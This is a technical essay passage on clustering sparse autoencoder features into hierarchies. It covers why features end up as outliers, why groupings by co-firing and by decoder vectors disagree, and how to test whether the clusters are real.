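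These results come from an informal post in October 2024, on SAEs that are now old. More recent studies often remove small groups before analysing the rest. *Anatomy of Post-Training* drops communities of fewer than four features before arriving at its 814 clusters. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) links decoder vectors of an SAE for Mistral-7B when their cosine is at least 0.5, and analyses only clusters of more than three vectors. This keeps the results readable, but it treats a pair of closely related features the same as a feature with no relatives.

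In the self-driving study, 38% of the features belonged to no group at the main threshold. This figure isn't comparable with the Gemma figure, because Gagvani and colleagues grouped features by co-firing after removing the rarest ones.

### Why a feature ends up alone

A dead feature has no activation pattern to compare. It still has a decoder vector, but training may have barely moved that vector from its random starting position. Rare and dense features have activation patterns, but features that fire at very different rates can't correlate strongly, so the two kinds stay far from each other and from most features in between.

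A rare feature may also look isolated because the sample is too small. Suppose two features each fire in one of every 100,000 blocks of text, and each fires in half of the blocks where the other does. A sample of 200,000 blocks would contain, on average, one block where both fire. About 37% of such samples would contain none, and the pair would look unrelated. With four times as many blocks, that chance falls to about 2%.

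Strict settings can turn members of good groups into outliers. According to the hdbscan documentation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, min_samples, the library's name for k, controls how much of the data becomes noise. It defaults to the minimum group size, so asking for larger groups also makes the algorithm stricter about density. In an example from the documentation's *Parameter Selection for HDBSCAN*, setting both values to 60 left most points as noise and produced only two clusters. Reducing min_samples to 1 put most points in clusters.

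Lim and colleagues used a value of 3 for both settings in at least one run. If the Gemma runs used similar values, there was little room to loosen the settings, so strict settings probably don't explain most of the 90%.

A researcher can check for this problem by repeating the clustering over a range of settings and plotting the share of noise. *Clustering without clusters* does this for minimum group sizes from 0.25% to 12% of the data. A feature dictionary would need a lower range. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, 0.25% is 41 features, so even the smallest setting would rule out a family the size of the compass group.

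Some features have no related features in the dictionary, but the model may still represent related concepts that the SAE failed to learn. If the largest Sonnet dictionary had contained a feature for only one London borough, instead of for about 60% of them, that feature might have looked isolated.

### Nearly perpendicular directions

High-dimensional geometry also makes it hard for decoder vectors to form loose groups. Given two random unit vectors in d dimensions, we can rotate the space so that one of them is (1, 0, …, 0). The cosine between them is then the first coordinate of the other, u₁.

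That coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its average is 0. Because u has length 1, its squared coordinates sum to 1:

u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d² = 1

A random direction favours no coordinate, so each squared coordinate has the same average, which must be 1/d. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore

1 / √d

Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the cosine similarities between random pairs of directions have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/48, or about 0.02. For GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.036.

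In a dictionary of 16,384 random directions with Gemma's dimension, a feature and its nearest neighbour would have a cosine similarity of about 0.08, and so a distance (1 − cos) of about 0.92. The average distance between features would be 1. HDBSCAN forms clusters from differences in density, which would be very small here.

Two features can therefore be much more similar than chance would explain and still be far apart in the tree. Among all 134 million pairs of those random directions, the highest cosine would be about 0.12. Two features with a cosine of 0.2, nearly ten standard deviations from zero, are almost certainly related in some way. But their distance is 0.8, so a cut low enough to produce tight groups would leave both ungrouped.

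Actual decoder vectors are not spread evenly over all directions. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that about 25% of the features in one SAE lay mostly in a subspace with 25% of the dimensions, and the others mostly in the remaining dimensions. For Gemma, a quarter of the dimensions would be 576, and random cosines within that subspace would have a standard deviation of 0.042 instead of 0.021. A cosine slightly above the range given by the simple formula is therefore not good evidence of a shared concept.

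Activation patterns have a similar baseline. If two patterns over n inputs are unrelated, the standard deviation of their correlation is about 1/√n, or 0.002 for 200,000 inputs. For very rare features, most chance correlations are just below zero and a few are much higher, so the standard deviation alone is a poor guide to how high a correlation can get by chance.

These causes call for different checks:

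| Possible cause | What to check | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Dead, rare or dense feature | Firing rate | Set it aside and report the number |
| Too little data | Whether it finds neighbours in a larger sample | More data |
| Strict setting | Share of noise at several settings | A lower k or minimum group size |
| Relatives missing from the dictionary | A larger dictionary for the same layer | Keep it as a group of one |
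| Nearly perpendicular decoder vectors | Nearest cosine against the random baseline | List its nearest neighbours, or try activation patterns |

### What to do with outliers

Filtering leaves some features out of every group by removing them before the tree is built. Firing rate is the usual criterion, but *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) filters by interpretability. It builds families only from features whose explanations predict their activations well, with both an F1 score and a correlation of at least 0.8. The resulting families are easier to read, but the filter also removes every feature that the explaining model failed to explain well. These may be the features that a researcher exploring an unfamiliar dictionary wants to see.

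More data can help with rare features in a tree built from activation patterns, but not in one built from decoder vectors, which are fixed once the SAE is trained.

Labelling outliers as noise keeps them without treating them as a group. They are worth clustering again on their own, because this may reveal a group that was too small or too loose for the original settings. *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* (2025) did this with the quarter of a student cohort that DBSCAN, a related algorithm, had labelled as noise. It compared these students with the others, then ran k-means, hierarchical clustering and HDBSCAN on them alone.

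One can also assign each outlier to its nearest group and report a confidence. The hdbscan library has an experimental option that gives every point a probability of belonging to each group. According to the hdbscan documentation's *How Soft Clustering for HDBSCAN Works*, noise points usually get low probabilities for every group, but the user can still see which group is closest and whether a point almost belonged to it.

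Membership probabilities can mislead when HDBSCAN misses a whole group. In the hdbscan documentation's *Soft Clustering for HDBSCAN*, the algorithm clusters images of handwritten digits and apparently finds no cluster for the digit 8, so the soft version treats the 8s as mixtures of other digits. If HDBSCAN missed a family of features in the same way, assigning each feature to its nearest group would scatter the family among unrelated topics. Low confidence would be the only warning, so the taxonomy should show the confidence of each assignment.

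Forcing every feature into a group without recording any confidence in the assignment is the worst option. In the earlier example, adding an unrelated feature at distance 0.95 from each of the three weekdays raises the average distance within the group from 0.2 to 0.575. If that feature is equally far from the months, the average distance between the two groups rises only from 0.7 to 0.76. The weekday group then looks loose and only slightly separated from the months, although the weekdays themselves are tightly grouped and well separated.

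The effect can be much larger when most features are outliers. Suppose a group contains n features with nearly the same decoder direction and m unrelated ones, all perpendicular to that direction and to one another. The cosine between the group's centre and the family's direction is

n / √(n² + m)

With 3 family members and 27 strangers, the cosine is 3/6, or 0.5, so the next merge under Ward linkage would depend heavily on the strangers. The same proportion of strangers affects a larger family less. With 17 members and 153 strangers, the cosine is about 0.81.

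*ConceptViz* (2025), a tool for exploring SAE features, cuts a Ward tree into 10, 30 and 90 groups, which puts every feature in a group, including outliers. If 90% of a 16,384-feature dictionary had no close relatives, 90 groups would average about 182 features each, of which only about 18 would belong to a clear family. A person who read ten features from a group would see one or two of those 18. *ConceptViz* groups features by their written explanations, where the share of outliers may be quite different, but any method that assigns every feature to a group risks producing groups of mostly unrelated features.

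For most purposes, it is probably best to build the main tree from features that have close relatives and list the others separately, each with its nearest group and its distance from that group. The reader can then see how much of the dictionary the tree leaves out.

### Whether outliers are worth reading

Readers can partly predict what a feature means from the others in its group, so after reading four features for "north", they learn little from a fifth. An outlier has no close neighbours, so readers can learn almost nothing about it from the tree. This is a good reason to read outliers individually, if enough of them turn out to have a clear meaning.

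The closest evidence comes from features that do not reappear when researchers retrain an SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights, then matched their features. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same counterpart, with cosines of at least 0.7. Two SAEs for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two for the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

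Paulo and Belrose call a feature with no counterpart in another dictionary an orphan. An orphan can still have close relatives in its own dictionary, in which case it is not an outlier. Dismissing orphans as accidents of training would often be wrong. One orphan fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865 on a test of how well it predicted where the feature fires, compared with an average of 0.72 for all features. The feature's best match in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10.

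Paulo and Belrose selected that example for its high score, so it is a favourable one. On average, features that reappeared in more SAEs had better explanations, and the rarest features were the least likely to reappear. If outliers follow the same pattern, they will include some clear and unusual concepts among many features that are hard to explain.

If 90% of the features in a 16,384-feature dictionary are outliers, reading them all at one minute each would take about 246 hours. Reading a random sample of 100 would take less than two hours and would estimate the share with a clear meaning to within about 10 percentage points. Tools can also help people find unusual features, as with the map in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), where the size of their circles makes rare or very specific ones stand out.

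After the sample, it makes sense to read the outliers that account for the most activation, since leaving them out of the tree hides the most about what the SAE does. Rare outliers need a different kind of test. Zhang and Wang point out that a feature active on 0.01% of tokens may never fire in a random test sample, in which case its explanation can't be checked. There is about a 90% chance that it won't fire in 1,000 random tokens. Paulo and Belrose avoided this by testing each explanation on 100 sequences where the feature fired and 100 where it did not.

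## Why groupings by activation and by weights disagree

Poupart found groups of chess features in their activation patterns but not in their decoder vectors. Clustering decoder vectors takes the least computation, but it will produce a poor tree if his result holds for other dictionaries. His evidence is thin, however, and a larger study of a language model found that the two kinds of grouping are related, but only loosely.

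### The chess comparison

Poupart took two clusters from the activation-based grouping and plotted the cosine similarities of their decoder vectors, within and between the clusters. If features that fire together also have similar decoder vectors, the similarities within a cluster should be higher than those between the two. He reports "no correlation" between the two sets of similarities, which is an odd thing to look for, since the useful comparison is between their averages. He calls the two clusters significant but doesn't define the word or give results for the other clusters.

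A plot of this kind can also hide a weak effect. The activations have 256 dimensions, so cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of 1/16, or about 0.06. Suppose the 20 features in a cluster have an average pairwise cosine of 0.03. No single pair would stand out, but the average over all 190 pairs has a standard error of only about 0.0045, so 0.03 would be more than six standard errors above zero.

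Poupart also plots the cosines between all the dictionary's decoder vectors and concludes that the learned directions stay independent, as in an ordinary SAE. This doesn't rule out small groups. If the 2,048 features fell into groups of ten, only about 0.4% of pairs would be in the same group, so a histogram of the cosines for every pair would look almost the same with or without the groups.

Poupart also treated the two kinds of data differently. He compressed the activation patterns with NMF, which can itself create groups. Decoder vectors are unsuitable for NMF, and he doesn't describe what he tried instead. His evidence therefore supports only the claim that the features in two activation-based clusters don't have obviously similar decoder vectors. It leaves open whether the decoder vectors form their own groups.

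### Two groupings of one Gemma dictionary

Li and colleagues tested the link on a whole dictionary, the 16,000-feature SAE from layer 12 of Gemma. They compared their co-firing groups, based on blocks of 256 tokens, with groups based only on the cosines between decoder vectors.

Both groupings used spectral clustering, which treats the similarities between features as link strengths in a network. The algorithm computes a few eigenvectors of a matrix describing the network and uses them to give each feature coordinates, which place strongly linked features close together. A simpler method such as k-means then divides the features into groups. The user chooses the number of groups, and the result is a single partition with no tree.

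Li and colleagues call the co-firing groups "lobes", by analogy with the brain. To see what each lobe does, they ran 10,000 documents through the model and recorded which lobe had the largest share of its features firing in each block of text. With two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe mostly divided into one part for short messages and dialogue, such as chat rooms and parliamentary proceedings, and another for long scientific papers. The lobes correspond to kinds of document, as we would expect from such large blocks.

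To compare the two groupings, they used adjusted mutual information (AMI). Ordinary mutual information measures how much a feature's group in one partition, U, reveals about its group in another, V:

I(U, V) = Σ p(u, v) log [ p(u, v) / (p(u) p(v)) ]

Here p(u, v) is the share of features that are in group u of the first partition and group v of the second. Even random partitions have some mutual information, and they have more of it when there are many groups. The adjusted version subtracts E, the amount expected by chance:

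AMI = (I(U, V) − E) / (½[H(U) + H(V)] − E)

The entropy H(U) is the mutual information of U with itself. AMI is 1 for identical partitions and averages 0 for random ones with the same group sizes.

Li and colleagues plot their adjusted mutual information (AMI) scores without printing the values. For partitions into roughly 10 to 1,000 groups, the marks on the AMI axis stop at 0.2, so even the best measure, phi, scored far closer to chance (0) than to a perfect match (1). When they shuffled the labels of the decoder-based grouping many times, the real score was 954 standard deviations above the mean of the shuffled scores.

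### What 954 standard deviations amount to

That number looks like a near-perfect match, but it depends heavily on the size of the dictionary. We can estimate the agreement behind it. The test probably used two lobes, because the axis of a companion test of accuracy starts at 0.5, which is chance level for two groups. Suppose that both groupings split 16,384 features into equal halves. With shuffled labels, 2n times the mutual information of n features roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which has a standard deviation of √2. The standard deviation of AMI is then

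√2 / (2 × 16,384 × log 2) ≈ 0.00006

and 954 of these come to about 0.06. This fits the published plot, whose AMI axis has marks up to 0.06.

An AMI of 0.06 is a weak match. If the two groupings put 64% of the features on the same side, the mutual information is

log 2 + 0.64 log 0.64 + 0.36 log 0.36 ≈ 0.040

Dividing by log 2 gives an AMI of 0.057, so the two groupings would agree on about 64% of the features, compared with 50% by chance.

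The number of standard deviations also depends on the measure of agreement and the size of the dictionary. The figure of 954 is for AMI, which grows roughly with the square of the excess agreement. Measured directly as a percentage, the same 64% agreement is only about 36 standard deviations above chance, and in a dictionary of 100 features it would be fewer than three. The 954 standard deviations are strong evidence that co-firing and direction are linked. But on this estimate, the decoder grouping would still put about a third of the features on the wrong side of the first division, taking the co-firing lobes as correct.

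In a companion test, Li and colleagues checked whether a feature's decoder vector predicts its lobe. They trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, on 80% of the features and tested it on the rest. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each lobe so that a large lobe can't dominate, was 74 standard deviations above the result for random directions. The marks on the accuracy axis run from 0.5 to 0.8, so the classifier did clearly better than guessing but still made many errors.

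A classifier can also succeed where a tree would fail, because it learns from the labels which direction matters. Suppose every code feature has a component of about +0.05 along some direction, every English feature has −0.05, and the vectors are otherwise random. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the random variation in one component has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so a classifier that found this direction could assign about 99% of the features correctly. But the average cosine would be only 0.0025 within a lobe and −0.0025 between lobes, while the cosines of random pairs also have a standard deviation of about 0.02. More than a quarter of the features would have their nearest neighbour in the other lobe, so agglomerative clustering could start with many wrong merges.

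Spectral clustering pools many weak similarities, so it would probably find the two lobes in this example. This may be one reason Li and colleagues found a link and Poupart didn't. Another is that their dictionary is eight times larger, which makes a weak link much easier to detect.

The link also varies by layer. In Gemma's layer 12, pairs of features with the most similar decoder vectors tended to have a higher phi than random pairs. This tendency was weaker in layer 0, where many features correspond to single words, and two words with similar meanings may seldom appear in the same text.

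### Similar directions that never fire together

Part of the disagreement comes from the unit in which a researcher counts co-firing. Take two features, one for Monday and one for Tuesday. Their decoder vectors may be similar because both words are weekdays, but a single token can't be both. If each fires on 1% of tokens and they never fire together, then

φ = (0 − 0.01 × 0.01) / (0.01 × 0.99) ≈ −0.01

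This is almost the same as the 0 of an unrelated pair. Now count by block. Timetables and diaries mention several weekdays, so suppose each feature appears in 10% of blocks and both appear in 6%:

φ = (0.06 − 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.56

The distance 1 − φ has fallen from 1.01 to 0.44, although the SAE, the text and the decoder vectors are unchanged. A tree based on blocks, unlike one based on tokens, would agree with the decoder tree about this pair. Poupart's samples are single squares, which are closer to tokens than to blocks, so his activation patterns would miss this kind of relationship unless NMF recovered it.

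Larger units also group features with unrelated directions. Features for indentation, closing brackets and the word "import" would all fire many times in a file of Python code. Any tree based on blocks would group them, but their decoder vectors need not be similar.

### How training widens the gap

The sparsity penalty discourages the pairs of features on which the two groupings would agree most. If two features have perpendicular decoder vectors of length 1 and always fire together at strength 1, they add a vector of length √2 to the reconstruction at a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them could add the same vector at a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore tends to merge features that always fire together into one, so the strongest co-firing relationships on single tokens may never appear in the dictionary.

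The sparsity penalty discourages features with similar decoder vectors from firing together. If two unit-length decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the component of the second perpendicular to the first has a length of only 0.44. Once the first feature is active, the second can add little new to the reconstruction, but it still incurs the same penalty per unit of activation. Absorption, in which a specific feature fires in place of a general one, also produces pairs of features with related meanings that seldom fire together.

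The SAE's design also affects how much the two groupings disagree. According to *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), a standard SAE computes all its feature strengths from a single projection of the activation, which encourages each feature to be nearly perpendicular to all the others. The paper's alternative is based on matching pursuit, which picks one feature at a time to explain what the earlier picks left unexplained. Its dictionary can contain closely aligned features, as long as they don't fire on the same input. A decoder tree for that kind of SAE might have much clearer groups, but token-level co-firing would be an even worse guide to them.

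### The encoder and decoder mismatch

A case with two features shows how far a feature's encoder vector, which helps determine when it fires, can be from its decoder vector. Suppose an activation is

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂

where the decoder vectors d₁ and d₂ have length 1 and cosine ρ. If the SAE is to read off f₁ without any interference from f₂, the encoder vector e₁ must be perpendicular to d₂. Within the plane of the two decoder vectors, this gives

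e₁ ∝ d₁ − ρd₂ and e₂ ∝ d₂ − ρd₁

The cosines follow directly:

cos(e₁, d₁) = √(1 − ρ²) and cos(e₁, e₂) = −ρ

When the two decoder vectors have a cosine of ρ = 0.8, each encoder vector has a cosine of only 0.6 with its own decoder vector, and the two encoder vectors have a cosine of −0.8. Using 1 − cos as the distance, a decoder tree would join the two features at a height of 0.2, but in an encoder tree they would be 1.8 apart, further than two perpendicular vectors.

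Real encoders don't separate features this exactly, since each feature has thousands of possible neighbours and a learned constant also affects when it fires. But *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* found the same tendency in practice. A feature's encoder and decoder vectors tended to be less similar when its decoder vector had a close neighbour. The paper's explanation is that similar features are harder for an encoder to tell apart. If so, the mismatch is worst for the features that form the tightest groups in a decoder tree.

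### Groups that share a low-dimensional space

Some decoder groups exist because one concept takes up several dimensions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* examines how Mistral-7B represents months. In layer 8, the activations for month names form a ring, and moving an activation around this ring changes the model's probabilities for different months.

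An ordinary SAE has to cover the ring with single directions. Suppose it spaces 12 features evenly around the circle and only the nearest one fires. Features for neighbouring months then have a cosine of 0.87, those three months apart have 0, and those six months apart have −1. The distance (1 − cosine) between January and July is therefore 2, the largest possible, even though both belong to the same ring. Average linkage would split the ring into arcs and join them higher in the tree. Single linkage would join all 12 features at a distance of 0.13, so its tendency to form chains, usually a fault, is useful here. A tree built from token-level firing would not group the ring, because no two of these features fire on the same token.

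The paper proves that this kind of splitting gets worse as the reconstruction improves. Suppose a concept has d dimensions and the SAE can use at most k features for it at once, with k smaller than d. The number of decoder vectors it needs to keep the error below ε is at least

C (t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

where t is the length of the activation and C doesn't depend on ε. For the plane that contains the ring, with one feature active at a time, the exponent is 1. Halving the permitted error therefore doubles this minimum.

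A second proof concerns SAEs with no limit on how many features they can use. Two perpendicular decoder vectors are enough to reconstruct any point in a plane, but the penalty on total strength still favours extra vectors between them, for the same reason that it favours a combined feature over a pair that always fires together. The proof doesn't cover SAEs that keep a fixed number of features instead of penalising strength.

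On month names in Mistral-7B, the 12 SAE features that contributed most to the ring provided only 28% of the activation from 77 features selected for responding to months. A researcher who found only those 12 in a tree would miss most of the activation. In the paper's own design, which gives each unit a small space of directions instead of a single direction, two of the eight selected groups provided 67%, though by a slightly different measure.

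Co-firing can also reveal shared spaces. In *SAE Latent Co-occurrence*, Clarke reports clusters of co-firing features in GPT-2 Small that together map out interpretable spaces, one of which seems to describe position within a web address. Most features in these clusters still make sense individually, but they act in combination, and some help resolve ambiguous language.

Clarke also found that the clusters become smaller and rarer as the SAE grows. This may be because, as on the ring, an SAE with few features must combine two neighbours to represent a point between them, so the neighbours fire together. An SAE with many features can usually represent the point with a single nearby feature. Neighbouring decoder vectors on the ring also become more similar as features are added, with their cosine rising from 0.87 for 12 features to 0.99 for 48. We would therefore expect groupings by activation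 and by weights to diverge further in larger dictionaries, at least when co-firing means firing on the same token.

*Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, combines both kinds of evidence. It describes clustering features by the statistical dependencies in their firing patterns, then examining the space spanned by each cluster's decoder vectors. The first step doesn't use those vectors, so the second is a partly independent check. If a cluster of 20 features spans only two or three dimensions, the features probably represent parts of one concept. If it spans about 20, as unrelated directions would, they may only share a topic.

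### Neurons grouped both ways

Before SAEs became common, Hod, Filan and colleagues tried both approaches on the neurons of image classifiers in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021). They linked neurons in adjacent layers by the size of the weight between them in the weight-based version, and linked neurons by the squared rank correlation of their activations in the activation-based version. They applied spectral clustering to each network of links, divided the clusters by layer, and compared each resulting group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

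A group counted as important if removing it hurt the classifier's performance, and as coherent if its neurons responded to the same features of the input. Both methods produced more groups of high importance than random grouping would, although the average group was not always more important than a random one. The groups were also reliably more coherent than random ones, except when Hod and colleagues measured coherence by the class of the image.

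This is good evidence that weights alone can reveal meaningful groups. However, these weights are connections between neurons, whereas a decoder vector describes what a feature adds to the reconstruction. The closest equivalent for an SAE would be to group features by which features in the next layer they influence. Hod and colleagues also tested each grouping against random groups rather than against the other grouping, and two quite different groupings can both pass that test.

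### Choosing a grouping for the question

Zhang and Wang describe a feature's strength as how much the SAE uses it on an input, and its decoder vector as what it represents. Different questions need one or the other:

| Question | What to group by |
|---|---|
| Which features are duplicates or fragments of one concept? | Decoder vectors |
| Which features combine on one token, image patch or square? | Activation patterns over single inputs |
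| Which features belong to the same topic or kind of document? | Co-firing in large blocks |
| Which features span a ring or another shared space? | Either one, then count the dimensions that each group spans |
| Which features have similar effects on the output? | The change when each feature is removed |

Duplicate features, whose decoder vectors are nearly identical, may take turns firing, because once one is active the other adds almost nothing. An activation tree could put them on distant branches, and a researcher would then count one concept twice. Co-firing in large blocks still seems the best starting point for exploring an unfamiliar dictionary by subject, where missing a few duplicates does little harm.

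### Comparing two trees

The simplest way to measure how much the two trees disagree is to cut both into the same number of groups, calculate the adjusted mutual information (AMI) between the groupings, and repeat at several levels. Both trees should contain the same features, since filters that remove rare or dense features might otherwise account for much of the difference.

Matching the number of groups is important. The documentation for spectralbrain, a Python library, warns that AMI and similar scores depend on the number and size of the clusters. It advises comparing only partitions of similar detail, or judging the score against random partitions with matching sizes. For example, suppose we cut a single tree into two equal groups and then into four, by halving each. The two cuts agree perfectly, but for a large dictionary their AMI is only

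log 2 / ½(log 2 + log 4) ≈ 0.67

Outliers can also distort the score. If both trees leave thousands of features ungrouped and the comparison treats these as one large group, AMI will mostly measure whether the trees have the same outliers. The calculation is worth repeating with only the features that both trees place in a group.

Comparing the two trees by cophenetic distance, the height at which a pair of features joins, avoids having to choose a cut. Rank correlation is suitable because the trees use different scales. The 134 million pairs in a dictionary of 16,384 features are not independent, so the usual formula would greatly overstate statistical significance. Shuffling the feature names in one tree and recomputing the correlation gives a fairer baseline.

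Most pairs of features join near the top, so the rank correlation mainly reflects the upper branches. To check the lower ones, a researcher can list each feature's ten nearest neighbours under both distances and count how many appear on both lists. In a dictionary of this size, the average overlap by chance would be about 0.006 features. An average overlap of one feature would be more than 160 times that level but would still leave nine of the ten neighbours on each list unshared.

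Activation trees also vary with the text used to build them, so perfect agreement with the decoder tree is unrealistic. The AMI between two activation trees built from separate halves of the text gives a rough ceiling. If that AMI is only 0.3, a score of 0.06 against the decoder tree is less bad than it would be if 1 were achievable.

The feature pairs on which the trees disagree are often worth inspecting. Two features that have similar directions but never activate on the same token may be duplicates, or they may represent alternatives such as Monday and Tuesday. Their top examples should quickly show which. Two features that often activate in the same documents but have unrelated directions probably share only a topic.

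## Testing whether the groups are real

Agglomerative clustering returns a tree for any table of distances, even one filled with random numbers. Similarly, *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012) notes that any network can be drawn as a dendrogram, whether or not it has any hierarchy. The branches are therefore not evidence that the groups are real, and a researcher has to test for that separately.

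### Fit to the distances

The cheapest check asks how well the tree reproduces the distances it came from. The cophenetic correlation, which *mdendro* (2023), a guide to a clustering package, credits to Sokal and Rohlf (1962), is the Pearson correlation between the original distances d and the cophenetic distances t:

c = Σ (d − d̄)(t − t̄) / √( Σ (d − d̄)² · Σ (t − t̄)² )

The sums run over all pairs of features. For the five-feature tree of weekdays, months and XML tags under average linkage, both averages are 0.71, and

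c = 0.659 / √(0.684 × 0.659) ≈ 0.98

Under average linkage, the height of each join is the mean of the original distances between the two groups it merges. This makes c² the share of the variance in the distances that the tree accounts for, which is 96% here. It also gives average linkage an advantage, since no other heights on a tree of the same shape would correlate better with the distances. Single and complete linkage both score slightly lower on the example, at 0.97. *Versatile linkage* (2019) also found higher values for average-type linkages.

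A high correlation does not show that groups exist. Suppose 19 features have no group structure, with distances that vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a twentieth feature is at distance 1 from all of them. The twentieth feature joins the tree last, and that join alone gives a correlation of at least 0.95. A dictionary with a few remote features could have a high correlation for the same reason.

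The cophenetic correlation also doesn't depend on the scale of the differences. If we replace every distance d in the five-feature example with 0.9 + 0.1d, all the distances fall between 0.92 and 1, as they might for nearly perpendicular decoder vectors, but the correlation is still 0.98.

The silhouette does notice this change. It scores one cut of the tree, and for each feature it compares a, the mean distance to the other members of its group, with b, the mean distance to the members of the nearest other group:

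s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the feature is much closer to its own group than to any other, and a negative score means another group is closer. By convention, a feature alone in its group scores 0. With the days, the months and XML as three groups, Monday has a = 0.2 and b = 0.75, so it scores 0.73. The average over all five features is 0.51, compared with 0.34 for two groups, so three groups fit better by this measure. With the compressed distances, the average for three groups falls to 0.04.

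The silhouette is higher for compact, well-separated groups, so it would score the ring of months described earlier too low, because opposite months are as far apart as possible. It also scores only one cut of the tree at a time, while Dasgupta's cost scores the whole tree. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) mentions Dasgupta's cost alongside cophenetic correlation. The cost is calculated by multiplying the similarity of each pair of features by the number of features under the join where they first meet, then adding up the results. A low cost means that similar features meet in small branches.

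With correlation as the similarity, the five-feature tree has a cost of 8.8. A tree that first pairs Monday with November and Tuesday with September has a cost of 10.6. The cost depends on the tree's shape and not on the heights of its joins, so it is useful for comparing two trees of the same features, but it can't show that either tree is good. If all pairs were equally similar, every tree would have the same cost.

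| Score | Original distances | Compressed distances | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cophenetic correlation | 0.98 | 0.98 | Heights that follow the distances |
| Average silhouette, three groups | 0.51 | 0.04 | Tight groups far from one another |
| Dasgupta's cost, as a share of the worse tree's | 0.83 | 0.83 | Similar features meeting in small branches |

### Comparing with data that has no groups

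None of these scores has a fixed value that separates real groups from accidental ones. A researcher can get a baseline by destroying the relationships between features and rebuilding the tree. For activation patterns, this means shuffling each feature's strengths across the inputs, independently of the other features. Every feature keeps its firing rate and range of strengths, but any remaining co-firing is due to chance.

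This baseline is most useful for rare features. Suppose 1,000 features each fire in two of 200,000 blocks of text. They form about 500,000 pairs, about ten of which should share a block by chance. Each of those ten pairs would have a correlation of about 0.5, so it could join at a height of 0.5, low enough to look like a real family. The shuffled trees would contain about as many such joins. If the real tree had 3,000 joins below some height and the average shuffled tree had 30, chance would account for roughly 1% of the real tree's joins below that height.

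The shuffle has to come before any NMF, because NMF can create groups by itself. Running the procedure on shuffled chess activations would show how much of the tidiness in Poupart's dendrogram comes from the factorisation. Shuffling whole documents is also better than shuffling single tokens, because features fire in bursts. Shuffling tokens would spread the bursts out and make accidental overlaps between documents look rarer or more common than they are.

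With enough data, however, almost any tree will pass the shuffle test. Over 200,000 independent inputs, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.002. The XML feature's correlation of 0.05 with the calendar features is therefore more than 20 standard deviations above zero, but it is still too weak to be a good reason to group them. A single influence on all features, such as text length, could also make every pair correlate slightly without producing any groups.

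A stricter baseline keeps the overall pattern of correlations and removes only the clusters. Kimes, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering*, test each join as follows:

1. Take the items under the join and fit a single Gaussian distribution, a cloud with one centre, to them.
2. Draw 1,000 artificial datasets of the same size from that distribution.
3. Cluster each one with the same linkage.
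4. Count how often the artificial data split at least as strongly as the real data. This share is the p-value.

Testing starts at the root and continues down a branch only while the joins pass. To limit false positives over the whole tree, the cutoff shrinks with the size of the branch. For a branch with Nⱼ of the N items, it is

α (Nⱼ − 1) / (N − 1)

where α is the chance of any false positive that the researcher will accept. In an illustration with 150 points, Kimes and colleagues test a join between groups of 43 and 53. Its height gives a p-value of 0.020, below the cutoff of 0.032 for α = 0.05.

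The same rule would be very strict for a feature dictionary. A group of 17 among 16,384 features, the size of the compass group in GPT-2 Small, would need a p-value below 0.00005. Counting over 1,000 simulations can't measure a value that small, so Kimes and colleagues also estimate small p-values from a curve fitted to the simulations. Starting at the root may be a bigger problem, because if most of a dictionary consists of scattered features, the top join may fail the test and the procedure would stop before reaching the small, tight families.

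A rejection may also just mean that the data are not Gaussian. Activation patterns are mostly zeros with a few large values, so they would often fail a Gaussian test even without groups. *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (2016) addresses this by comparing the clusters with those expected from a single-peaked distribution that need not be Gaussian.

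For decoder vectors, the simplest baseline is a set of random directions. In a Gemma-sized dictionary, the highest cosine expected by chance is about 0.12, so hardly any of the baseline's joins would fall below a cosine distance of 0.88. A fairer baseline gives the random vectors the same spread in each dimension as the real ones, which favour some dimensions. Li and colleagues used random unit vectors to test whether a feature's decoder vector predicts its co-firing lobe, but that test gives little evidence about any single branch.

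The most demanding baseline replaces the trained network with one that has random weights. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, and automatically written explanations of the features could still score highly. A tree built from such an SAE would probably have some readable branches, because even a random network's activations contain information about the input word. If those branches were as clear as the trained network's, the trained network's tree would mostly describe the text, as Chater and Conkey's comparison suggested for Elman's words.

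### Resampling the inputs

A group that passes these tests may still depend on the particular texts in the sample. In *Nested partitions from hierarchical clustering statistical validation*, Bongiorno, Miccichè and Mantegna (2019) test this for average linkage with 1 − r as the distance. They compare the height at which each group forms with the height at which it merges into a larger one. They then repeatedly resample the inputs with replacement and recompute both heights for the same members. The p-value is the share of resamples in which the second height is no greater than the first.

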